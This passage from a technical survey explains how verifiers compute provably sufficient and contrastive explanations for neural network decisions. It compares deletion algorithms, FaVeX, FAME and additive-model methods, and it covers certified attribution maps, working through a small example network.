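2. Free the next feature, along with all those already freed, and query the verifier.
3. If the verifier returns "proved", leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again permanently.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return the ones that are still fixed.

The table shows two runs on the example network at (1, 1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6.

| Order | Free to vary | Smallest margin | Consequence |
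|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x₁ | 0.9 | x₁ stays free |
| | x₁, x₂ | 0.3 | x₂ stays free |
| | x₁, x₂, x₃ | −0.2 | x₃ is fixed; the explanation is {x₃} |
| 3, 2, 1 | x₃ | 0.4 | x₃ stays free |
| | x₂, x₃ | −0.2 | x₂ is fixed |
| | x₁, x₃ | 0.4 | x₁ stays free; the explanation is {x₂} |

With a complete verifier, the result is always subset-minimal. The algorithm fixes a feature only after finding a counterexample, which shows that freeing the feature can change the decision. Freeing other features later enlarges the perturbation set, so the counterexample remains valid. The algorithm therefore also provides, without extra computation, a nearby input for each fixed feature that the network classifies differently.

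Both explanations in the table are correct, and the order in which pixels are tested determines which one the user sees. Ignatiev and colleagues tested the pixels of handwritten digits from the top left to the bottom right. The explanations consisted largely of pixels near the bottom, because the algorithm had already freed most of those at the top. Wu and colleagues measured how much the predicted class's score fell when they blacked out or inverted each pixel, and tested the pixels with the smallest effect first. For their digit classifier, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

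### How sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other

At ε = 0.6 the example network has only one minimal contrastive explanation, {x₂, x₃}. Changing both features can produce class B, but changing only one of them cannot, even if x₁ also changes. Class A is therefore guaranteed if and only if at least one of x₂ and x₃ is fixed. This explains both results of the deletion algorithm.

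Huang and Marques-Silva prove the general rule, extending an earlier result for explanations without a radius. The minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The argument has two parts:

- Suppose a set S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation. All the features in that explanation are then free, and changing them can alter the decision, so S is not sufficient.
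- Suppose S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. The free features then contain no contrastive explanation, so no permitted change to them alters the decision, and S is sufficient.

Conversely, the minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of features that include at least one feature from every sufficient explanation. A program that has found all explanations of one type can therefore calculate all those of the other type without querying the verifier again.

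La Malfa and colleagues use this relationship to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changes to protected words alone, such as a film director's name, can alter it. The protected words then contain a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient explanation must include at least one of them. They test for bias by searching for a sufficient explanation that excludes all the protected words. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", no such explanation existed at a radius of 0.05. The test has the weakness described in the previous section, because the embedding that changes the decision may not belong to any real name.

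### The explanation changes with the attacker's strength

The example network has different explanations at different radii.

| Radius | Minimal contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | the empty set |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | {x₂, x₃} | {x₂} and {x₃} |
| 0.75 to 1 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | {x₂} and {x₁, x₃} |
| 1 to 1.5 | {x₂} and {x₃} | {x₂, x₃} |
| above 1.5 | {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

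At ε = 0.4 the decision is certified even when every feature can change, so none needs to stay fixed. At ε = 0.8 an attacker who controls x₁ and x₂ can lower both to 0.2, which gives a margin of −0.1, so fixing x₃ alone is no longer enough. x₁ is now part of a minimal explanation, although it appeared in none at ε = 0.6. Above ε = 1.5 the only sufficient explanation is the entire input, as it would be if the features could take any value.

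A set of features that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius, but may not be at a larger one. An explanation found for a strong attacker is therefore sufficient against a weaker one, though it may contain features that are no longer needed.

In a defence, the threat model determines the radius. An explanation often involves no attacker, so the choice of radius is partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues show how this choice changes the explanation for a handwritten 0. When pixels could change by 1% of their range, the explanation was empty. At 5% the outline of the digit began to show, and at 100% the decision depended on far more of the image. They suggest colouring each pixel by the radius at which it joins the explanation, so that the reader can see how the explanation grows.

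### The cost of a minimal or smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm makes one query per feature, so a 784-pixel image takes 784 queries, each an NP-complete problem for a ReLU network.

Finding a smallest explanation is harder. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that, for logical constraints in general, it is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, a class thought to lie beyond NP. A solver has to find a set of features that guarantees the decision however the other features change, and rule out all smaller sets. In the worst case this takes exponentially many queries, each of which may take exponential time.

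Their algorithm uses the relationship between the two types of explanation. It keeps a list of contrastive explanations found so far and always tests a smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. For the example network at ε = 0.8, a run might go as follows:

1. The list is empty, so the algorithm tests the empty set. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0.2, −0.3), which differs from the input in x₂ and x₃. The algorithm adds {x₂, x₃} to the list.
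2. {x₂} and {x₃} both share a feature with this set. Suppose the algorithm tests {x₃}. The verifier returns (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), so {x₁, x₂} joins the list.
3. Only {x₂} now shares a feature with both sets using a single feature. The verifier returns "proved", and {x₂} is a smallest explanation.

If the deletion algorithm had tested the features in the order 2, 1, 3, it would have returned {x₁, x₃} instead. It would have freed x₂ first, and then could not have freed x₁ or x₃.

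In practice, finding a smallest explanation may not be worth the extra time. Ignatiev and colleagues explained decisions on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. For three of the datasets, the search for smallest explanations did not finish within 30 minutes. For the other nine, the smallest explanations were on average only 0.1 to 2 features shorter than the subset-minimal ones. The difference was largest on a hepatitis dataset, where the average length fell from 11.4 to 9.4 features and the average time rose from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds.

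La Malfa and colleagues sped up the search by looking for attacks that change as few words as possible. Each of these attacks adds a small contrastive set to the list and rules out many candidates at once. For one short film review, the improved search took 79 seconds, while the original had not finished after two hours.

### A loose verifier gives a longer explanation

The deletion algorithm fixes a feature whenever the verifier fails to return "proved", including when it returns "unknown". At ε = 0.6, interval bounds in the order 1, 2, 3 give the following results:

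- With x₁ free, the first unit outputs at least 1.4 and the second at most 1.1, so the bound on the margin is 1.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −0.2. The algorithm fixes x₁, although the true minimum is 0.9.
- With x₂ free, the second unit outputs exactly 0.5 and the bound is 0.4. The algorithm leaves x₂ free.
- With x₂ and x₃ free, the bound is −0.2, which is also the true minimum. The algorithm fixes x₃.

The result is {x₁, x₃}, whereas a complete verifier gives {x₃} for the same order. The longer explanation is still sufficient, because a sound verifier never frees a feature wrongly. But it includes x₁ only because the bounds were loose, and the reader can't tell this from the list of features.

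Wu and colleagues measured how replacing a complete verifier with bounds that do no splitting affects explanations for images. For handwritten digits with a radius of 5%, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels and the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs with a radius of 0.5%, the explanation grew only from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed, because simple bounds settle most queries when the radius is this small.

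Timeouts have the same effect as loose bounds. De Palma and colleagues report that researchers have computed explanations known to be subset-minimal only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. Faster algorithms reduce the time for larger networks, but many queries still end without an answer.

### What the early experiments produced

The early results for images required small networks and a lot of time. The table gives averages for subset-minimal explanations.

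| Source | Task | ReLU units | Permitted change | Explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | telling two digits apart | 15 or 20 | any value | 64% of 784 pixels | 53 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | ten digits | 20 | 5% | 23% of 784 pixels | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | ten traffic signs | 20 | 0.5% | 35% of 1,024 pixels | 854 seconds |

Wu and colleagues also explained the decisions of a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, using bounds computed without splitting. Each image took nearly two and a half hours, and the explanations were not necessarily minimal.

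Many of the pixels in the digit explanations were black background. A white stroke there could have turned the digit into another one, so the network's decision depended on there being no stroke there. Another network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. It outputs a number instead of a class, so a sufficient explanation guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. Some explanations for this network also included background, in this case empty tarmac at the bottom of the picture, where the line would have appeared if the aircraft had been in a different position.

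Huang and Marques-Silva tested 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. These networks have only five input features, so an explanation took five queries. Even so, Huang and Marques-Silva allowed up to 80 minutes per query, and explanations took longer at a radius of 0.1 than at 0.05.

For text, La Malfa and colleagues used networks with up to 20,000 parameters and represented each word by just five numbers. When every word could move within a ball of radius 0.01, the faster of their two algorithms typically found an explanation of about 5 words in 8 seconds. At a radius of 0.1, finding an explanation of 7 or 8 words took about 42 minutes. The times varied enormously from one text to another.

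A shorter explanation is not always evidence of a better method. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their results with those of Shih and colleagues on the voting record of one member of the US Congress, whom the classifiers identified as a Republican. The smallest explanation for a Bayesian network used 9 of the 16 votes, and subset-minimal explanations for four neural networks used 3 to 5. Ignatiev and colleagues counted the shorter explanations in favour of their approach, but each explanation describes a different classifier, and the neural networks may have relied on fewer votes.

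### Comparison with LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Most common explanation tools offer no proof. LIME fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. SHAP scores each feature by its average effect on the output when combined with different sets of other features. Anchors searches for a set of features that preserves the decision in nearly all random variations of the rest.

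A weighted sum can approximate a network well near the input but reveal little about which features are enough to guarantee the decision when fixed. Very close to (1, 1, 0.5), the example network's margin is x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, so a good fit gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ and x₃ weights of 1. These weights don't show that fixing either x₂ or x₃ is enough at ε = 0.6. At ε = 0.8 the zero weight is misleading, because fixing x₃ guarantees the decision only if x₁ is fixed as well.

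Anchors comes closest to a sufficient explanation, but it measures *precision*, the probability that the decision stays the same under a random change. Like probabilistic robustness, high precision does not rule out rare harmful changes. For the example network at ε = 0.6, the failure probability of 1/72 calculated earlier gives the empty set a precision of 98.6%. The empty set would meet a 95% precision requirement, even though an attacker can change the decision.

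La Malfa and colleagues found that such cases are common. They tested whether explanations that Anchors had produced for two collections of texts were sufficient when each of the other words could vary within a box around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours.

| Network and texts | Average precision | Provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 97.5% | 7.5% |
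| Convolutional, film reviews | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 97.1% | 5.4% |

The boxes were small compared with the range of replacement words that Anchors had sampled, so one might have expected most of the explanations to hold. But some of the failures may occur only at points in a box that do not correspond to any word.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for images, but their results are harder to interpret. They kept the pixels that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations preserved the decision in all 1,000 replacements per image. Their results table lists VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel. They did not test whether VeriX's explanations would preserve the decision if the rest of the picture were replaced.

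The same caution applies to the size of explanations. VeriX's digit explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 495 for Anchors and 433 for LIME, but they would have included more pixels at a larger radius. The difference in speed is clearer, as VeriX took 175 seconds per digit, Anchors took 13 and LIME took 9.

The two approaches can also work together. La Malfa and colleagues start with the words that Anchors selected and search for the fewest additional words that make the explanation provably sufficient. The user keeps the original explanation and can see which words it lacked.

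## Computing verified explanations on larger networks

The deletion algorithm sends the verifier one query per feature. It must run the queries one at a time, because each answer determines which features are free in the next query. For a 784-pixel image and a limit of 60 seconds per query, this can take 13 hours. Researchers have found several faster methods, but some no longer guarantee a minimal explanation, and others work only for particular kinds of network.

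### Testing features in groups

VeriX+, a 2024 successor to VeriX from Wu and colleagues, tries to free many features with one query. As Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAME*, it splits the untested features in half and queries the verifier with one half free. If the verifier returns "proved", all the features in that half stay free. Otherwise VeriX+ halves the group again, down to single features if necessary. This gives the same explanation as testing the features one at a time in the same order. If only one of 1,024 pixels has to stay fixed, halving finds it in about 30 queries at most.

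This works best when the features that can be freed come one after another, so the order affects both speed and the size of the explanation. VeriX+ bounds how far the predicted class's score could fall if only one feature varied, and starts with the features that have the least effect. De Palma and colleagues use the margin instead of the score, since the margin determines the decision. For a traffic sign network with 20 ReLU units, the average explanation had 737 features in the original VeriX order, 357 in the VeriX+ order and 352 in theirs.

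When most features have to stay fixed, halving wastes queries on groups that fail. On convolutional networks with large explanations, De Palma and colleagues found halving slower than testing features one at a time in three of four comparisons. Their algorithm, FaVeX, starts by testing groups but switches permanently to single features once a query about a single feature fails.

### Reusing work from the previous query

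Two consecutive queries often differ by only one free feature, but an ordinary verifier starts each one from scratch. FaVeX saves the list of cases that the verifier split the previous query into and starts the next query from there. If the list grows too long, FaVeX discards it.

FaVeX also narrows the search for counterexamples. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are free in the example network at ε = 0.6. No counterexample exists, because the lowest margin, reached at (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), is 0.3. When x₃ is also freed, FaVeX keeps x₁ and x₂ at 0.4 and varies only x₃. Lowering x₃ to −0.1 gives a margin of −0.2, so a search over one variable finds a counterexample in a three-dimensional set. A narrowed search can miss counterexamples, so if it finds none, the verifier must still run as usual.

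The table shows how each step changed the average time to explain a traffic sign for a network with 100 ReLU units. The explanations stayed at about 287 features.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 seconds |
| Groups only | 477 seconds |
| Groups and reused cases | 275 seconds |
| Groups, reused cases and narrowed search | 55 seconds |
| FaVeX, which also switches to single features | 30 seconds |

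Reusing cases brought no benefit on much larger networks. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large number of ReLU units, which makes a good split for one query unlikely to help with the next.

### Separating unknowns from counterexamples

De Palma and colleagues tested the standard method on two larger networks, CNN-7 (the seven-layer design described earlier, with about 230,000 ReLU units) and a three-layer version with about 25,000. With 60 seconds per query, the method found no counterexamples, so every feature in its explanations was there only because the verifier had failed to reach an answer.

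The standard method fixes a feature after an "unknown", so the next query covers a set of almost the same size. Such a set can be too large for the verifier to prove anything about and still too small for a search to find a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues therefore let undecided features keep varying in later queries. This enlarges the set until counterexamples become easy to find. The method sorts the features into three groups:

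- *invariants*, which the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the decision
- *counterfactuals*, for which it found a counterexample when they varied along with the invariants and the unknowns
- *unknowns*, for which it reached no answer

The counterfactuals and unknowns together form a sufficient explanation, which De Palma and colleagues call *verifier-optimal*. The table gives averages over ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation.

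| Network and images | L∞ radius | Standard: size | Standard: time | Verifier-optimal: counterfactuals + unknowns | Verifier-optimal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes | 160 + 94 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 hours | 210 + 252 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 452 | 4.0 hours | 207 + 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours | 467 + 266 | 1.8 hours |

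On CIFAR-10 with CNN-7, nearly all of the time saved comes from the new definition, since testing features one at a time under that definition took only 1.9 hours. For digits, the rest of FaVeX matters more, reducing the time from 2.2 to 1.2 hours and increasing the number of counterfactuals from 142 to 207.

The new explanations are less than 3% larger, but they are less informative about which features are needed. In a standard explanation, a counterexample for a feature shows that the feature can't be dropped. Here the counterexample may depend on changing unknown features that the explanation holds fixed. For example, the example network was tested at ε = 0.6 with a verifier that uses interval bounds and a search for counterexamples. Testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves x₁ and x₂ unknown and makes x₃ a counterfactual, so the explanation contains all three, even though x₁ and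 x₂ are sufficient without x₃. With the same verifier and order, the standard method gave the shorter explanation {x₁, x₃}.

These networks were also unusually favourable test cases, because their developers had trained them to be easy to verify. The training radius on CIFAR-10 was 2/255, an eighth of the radius used to explain CNN-7's decisions. De Palma and colleagues describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

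### Freeing many features from one bound

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees most features without testing them in sequence. It starts from the linear bounds described earlier, which give a lower bound on the margin as a weighted sum of the features. Each feature's worst effect on this sum is independent of the others. Freeing a feature can lower the bound by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight.

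For the example network at ε = 0.6, the second unit's input lies between −0.7 and 1.7, and the linear bound is

m ≥ 0.292x₁ + x₂ + 0.708x₃ − 0.996

At the input (1, 1, 0.5) the right-hand side is 0.65. Freeing x₁ adds 0.175 to the left-hand side, freeing x₂ adds 0.6 and freeing x₃ adds 0.425. Any set of features whose contributions add up to less than 0.65 can be freed safely. The two smallest contributions, from x₁ and x₃, add up to 0.6, which leaves a margin of at least 0.05. FAME therefore frees both features at once and returns {x₂}.

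Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound. The smallest margin is 0.4 when only x₂ or only x₃ is free, so a verifier would return "proved" both times, but freeing both features allows a margin of −0.2. FAME avoids this mistake because the costs of x₂ and x₃ add up to 1.025, which exceeds the limit.

A counterexample stays valid when more features become free, so FAME can safely run attacks on many features in parallel to find ones that must stay fixed.

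With more than two classes, each rival class has its own bound and limit, and freeing a feature can use up a different amount of each limit. Choosing the largest set of features that respects all the limits is NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues instead use a rule that always frees the feature that uses up the smallest share of its tightest limit. In a single round, this was about ten times faster than an exact solver, and the results differed by about nine features or fewer on average.

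The first bounds are often loose because they allow every feature to vary. FAME therefore also computes bounds for when only a limited number of features may change. In the example network, if at most one feature may change, the second unit's input stays between −0.1 and 1.1. The bound at the input then rises from 0.65 to 0.95, close to the true margin of 1. After freeing some features, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more. When it cannot free any group, it tests the remaining features individually with the same kind of bound.

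The result is minimal only with respect to these bounds, and an exact verifier might free more features. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore ran FAME both alone and followed by VeriX+ to obtain a truly subset-minimal explanation. They used small networks, with only 20 ReLU units in the fully connected ones, and set the radii to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
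|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138 s |

For the convolutional traffic sign network, FAME was 25 times faster than VeriX+ and gave a slightly smaller explanation. But much of this speedup came from not proving that the explanation was minimal. When FAME included that proof, it took about a quarter less time than VeriX+. For the fully connected traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+ even after the final step, because a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest possible one.

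Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. VeriX+ with an exact solver ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated tightening freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The full procedure adds steps that should only free more pixels, but they report a lower average of 241 for it and do not explain the difference. More than half of the image stays fixed in either case.

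### Making each exact query easier

Other researchers simplify the problem that the solver receives. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Shahaf Bassan and four colleagues merge units to build a smaller network, so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. Such an explanation may contain features that the original network doesn't need, so they restore the network's detail step by step and remove features from the explanation. Stopping early saves time, but the explanation may not be minimal.

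Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, keep the explanations minimal. They try interval bounds first and call an integer-programming solver only if these fail. The intervals also show which ReLU units have inputs that can't change sign, so the solver needs fewer binary variables. The method produces the same explanations as the older one by Ignatiev and colleagues, which sends every query to the solver. For a digit network with six layers of 12 units, the total time for 180 images fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds.

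The method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. On the largest digit network, solving took only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds, and computing the bounds and rewriting the constraints took most of the time.

*Domain slicing* halves a feature's range and solves each half separately, using the input splitting described earlier. Suppose only x₁ is free in the example network at ε = 0.6. In the half where x₁ is between 1 and 1.6, the second unit always has a positive input and needs no switch. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) tested slicing on five small datasets in *Slice and Explain*. For networks with four layers of 16 units, slicing three features reduced the total time by 40% on a heart disease dataset but increased it by 19% on a car dataset. Slicing didn't help any of the two-layer networks.

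Slicing also leaves the explanations unchanged, but it is practical for only a few features because each one doubles the number of subproblems. Three sliced features give eight subproblems, and 20 would give over a million. Queiroz and colleagues chose the features at random, so a better choice might save more time.

### Networks with cheap smallest explanations

A developer can also choose a network whose structure makes explanations easy to compute. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

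f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the sign of f determines the decision. A feature's drop is the most that changing it within the radius can move the total towards the other class. Because the effects add up exactly, a set of features can vary safely if and only if the sum of their drops doesn't exceed the margin. FAME uses the same arithmetic, but with only upper limits on the drops, because most networks are not additive.

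Freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives a smallest explanation. Suppose the margin is 1 and the drops are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three uses 0.9 of the margin, so the explanation contains one feature. Freeing the feature with the largest drop first would leave only 0.1, too little to free any other, so the explanation would contain three features, though it would still be subset-minimal.

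Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, query the verifier about each one-feature network in parallel and narrow the range of each drop until the ranges no longer overlap. They can then sort the features without computing the drops exactly. Next, they use binary search to find how many features can be free, which takes about log₂ n queries to the full model for n features, instead of the exponentially many that a general network can require.

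On a breast cancer dataset, their explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds. The deletion algorithm, which tested the least sensitive features first, gave explanations of 16.3 features in 637 seconds. On a credit dataset, the deletion algorithm with the same order gave explanations almost as small as theirs (3.82 features against 3.76) but took three times as long. On a home-equity loan dataset, their method gave smaller explanations but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

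People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's effect at sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature, explanations took 5 to 7 seconds. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on the credit dataset and 25% on the loan dataset, because samples can miss a narrow dip in a feature's effect.

These guarantees rely on an additive architecture, which can't represent an effect that depends on two features together, such as the ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in the example network.

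### Adding interactions between features

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models that add up components, each of which can depend on several features. They proved that finding a smallest explanation for these models is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as it is for general networks, even if the number of features per component has a fixed limit. The problem is hard because components can share features, so their worst cases may require different values of the same feature.

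One solution is a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a shared feature may take a different value in each component. Suppose x₂ can be 0 or 1 and two components depend on it. One outputs −2 at x₂ = 0 and 3 at x₂ = 1, and the other outputs 3 at x₂ = 0 and −2 at x₂ = 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can vary. Under the stricter definition, both components could output −2, for a total of −4, so x₂ has to stay fixed. Any explanation that meets the stricter definition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient explanation may exist.

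The other solution restricts the model. Refaeli and colleagues merge all components that share features, directly or through other components. If every merged group contains only a few features, they can treat the groups like the single features of an additive model. Their method then returns a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense.

They compared both solutions with the deletion algorithm on nine datasets, using models with interactions between pairs of features. With the stricter definition, their method was fastest on eight datasets but gave the smallest explanations on average on only four. With restricted models, it gave the smallest explanations on all nine and was fastest on seven. On the home-equity data, these explanations contained 21% of the features and took 12 minutes to compute on average, compared with at least 55% and 50 minutes for the deletion algorithm.

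The restriction lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with models that used all pairs. Allowing larger interactions improved a model of bicycle rentals from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of four features. But the merged groups then contained up to six features, and the method no longer finished for every input.

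## Attribution maps with guarantees, and what a robustness proof relies on

Sufficient explanations come with a proof but can take hours to compute. Many people instead explain decisions with an *attribution map*, which scores each feature by its estimated importance and usually comes without a proof. Researchers have used verifiers and smoothing to compute these scores and to limit how far an attacker can change a map. They have also examined robustness proofs to see which internal parts of a network they depend on.

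### Changing the map but not the decision

One simple attribution map is the gradient of the margin, which lists how fast the margin changes with each feature. For the example network at (1, 1, 0.5) it is (0, 1, 1), so x₁ appears not to matter. Lowering x₁ by 0.3 and raising x₃ by 0.3 gives the input (0.7, 1, 0.8). There the second unit outputs 0 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0), so x₁ appears to matter and x₃ does not. The class is still A, and the margin has risen from 1 to 1.2.

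A certificate for the decision doesn't rule this out. The decision is stable at every radius below 0.5, but changes of just over 0.25 can alter the map.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) describes similar attacks on real networks. Some attackers made imperceptible changes to an image so that the map highlighted features they chose. Others changed the network's weights, which corrupted its maps for many inputs at once without affecting its accuracy. Researchers have shown that altered weights can hide a model's bias.

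### Bounds on the gradient

Wicker and colleagues calculate a range for each entry of the gradient over all permitted inputs or weights. As in Abstract Gradient Training, the method for certifying against poisoned data, they carry intervals forwards through the network and then backwards, but here they bound the effect of each feature instead of each weight. The calculation takes about as long as four runs of the network. The ranges are sound but can be wider than necessary.

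In the example network, each ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. At ε = 0.2 both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the gradient is (0, 1, 1) throughout the box. At ε = 0.4 the second unit's slope can be 0 or 1, so the scores of x₁ and x₃ can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1, while the score of x₂ remains 1.

To rule out a particular false map, the defender finds the closest map to it within these ranges and checks that the two differ enough. The defender can also find the map in these ranges that is furthest from the original, which bounds the damage an attacker can do without a particular target.

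Ordinary networks gave ranges too wide to be useful, so Wicker and colleagues added the total width of the ranges to the training loss. On all six datasets they tested, only networks trained this way received useful certificates.

- **Finance.** On two datasets, one about income and one about credit, the attacker tried to push gender into the five highest-scoring features. The new training method did not reduce accuracy.
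- **Handwritten digits.** The attacker tried to move the highlights to a small square near a corner. For one network, the researchers certified that no image whatsoever could produce such a map. Each increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered accuracy by about 2%.
- **Medical images.** On pictures of skin conditions and chest X-rays, they certified maps against changes of 0.025 per pixel or 2.5% per weight. Accuracy fell by 5% and 3%. The sixth dataset was also medical.

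The training penalty reaches zero when the gradient is constant throughout the box, so the network is linear there. Some of the stability therefore comes from making the network simpler. A classifier that computes a single weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere, so altering the input cannot change its attribution map.

### Guarantees from smoothing

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee the stability of the decision that an attribution map is supposed to explain. In their example, SHAP selected the most important quarter of a goldfish photograph. With the rest blacked out, an image transformer still classified the photograph as a goldfish, but revealing one more patch changed the classification to axolotl.

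Their method averages the network's class probabilities over copies of the input in which each feature stays visible with probability λ. Any one feature is visible in only a share λ of the copies, so revealing it can change a class's average probability by at most λ. The lead of the top class, pA − pB, therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per revealed feature, and the decision survives the addition of up to

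(pA − pB) / (2λ)

features. With λ = 0.25 and a lead of 0.9 this is 1.8, so one extra patch is safe. If the calculation starts from the full image, the same formula gives the number of unselected patches that can be hidden. Choosing the hidden features in a coordinated way makes it possible to compute the average exactly in 64 runs, so the guarantee has no chance of error.

The lead can't exceed 1, so the guarantee at λ = 0.25 never covers more than two added patches, and a smaller λ lowers accuracy. These limits look pessimistic, because when Xue and colleagues searched for harmful additions or removals, the decision often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the image.

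The guarantee is weaker in one respect than that of a sufficient explanation, because it covers only hiding the other patches or showing their original content, whereas a sufficient explanation covers every value within the radius. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from altering the photograph so that SHAP selects different patches.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid smoothing by estimating how often the decision stays the same when up to r extra features are revealed. They test randomly chosen sets of extra features and count the sets that leave the decision unchanged. For any network and any number of features, 738 random sets are enough to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. On image classifiers, the decision stayed the same more often for features selected by LIME and SHAP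 than for features selected by gradient-based methods. On a language model, the methods differed little.

As with other sampled guarantees, rare failures can go undetected. In their tests, an image has 196 patches and the explanation contains 49 of them. There are about 530,000 ways to add three or fewer of the other 147. If exactly one of these changes the decision, 738 samples will miss it more than 99.8% of the time.

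Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the map itself, one pixel at a time. They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of an image and record whether each pixel is among the top K%, for a chosen K. They label a pixel important if they can establish that it would be in the top K% for more than 75% of all noisy copies, and unimportant if they can establish that it would be outside the top K% for more than 75%. Otherwise they abstain. By the same argument as for smoothed classifiers, the label can't change within an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), which is 0.10 for their noise level of σ = 0.15. A change of this size could alter one colour value by a tenth of its full range.

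| Method | Permitted change | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | all features, or all weights, within a limit | each gradient score stays within a known range |
| Xue and colleagues | revealing or hiding a few features | the smoothed classifier's decision stays the same |
| Jin and colleagues | revealing up to r features at random | the decision stays the same for roughly a known share of additions |
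| Anani and colleagues | any change to the image within an L2 radius | certified pixels keep their labels in the smoothed map |

A stable map can still be wrong about what the network uses. A method that highlighted the same pixels in every picture would get a perfect certificate under Anani and colleagues' procedure. They found something close to this when they tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. When they computed gradient maps at the last layer of one classifier instead of at the input, they could certify a very high share of pixels, but the maps were nearly constant grids. In a test with four pictures side by side, these maps highlighted the picture of the right class no more often than chance.

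Deleting the pixels that these grids marked as important sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. Such a drop normally counts as evidence that a map is faithful, but Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid pattern of the deleted pixels itself disrupted the classifier. Two methods did well on all three of stability, localisation and deletion: RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, and LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the layers.

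### Scores computed from robustness

Many attribution methods measure a feature's importance by removing it, usually by setting it to zero. In images this turns pixels black, which barely changes those that are already dark, so an explanation may miss a black dog. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the smallest change to a set of features that alters the decision. A small change should be enough if the set contains the important features, while altering the decision with those features held fixed should take a large change to the others.

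In the example network at (1, 1, 0.5), changing x₂ and x₃ by an L2 distance of 0.707 produces a tie, but x₁ alone has to change by 1.5. The pair {x₂, x₃} is the best by both criteria.

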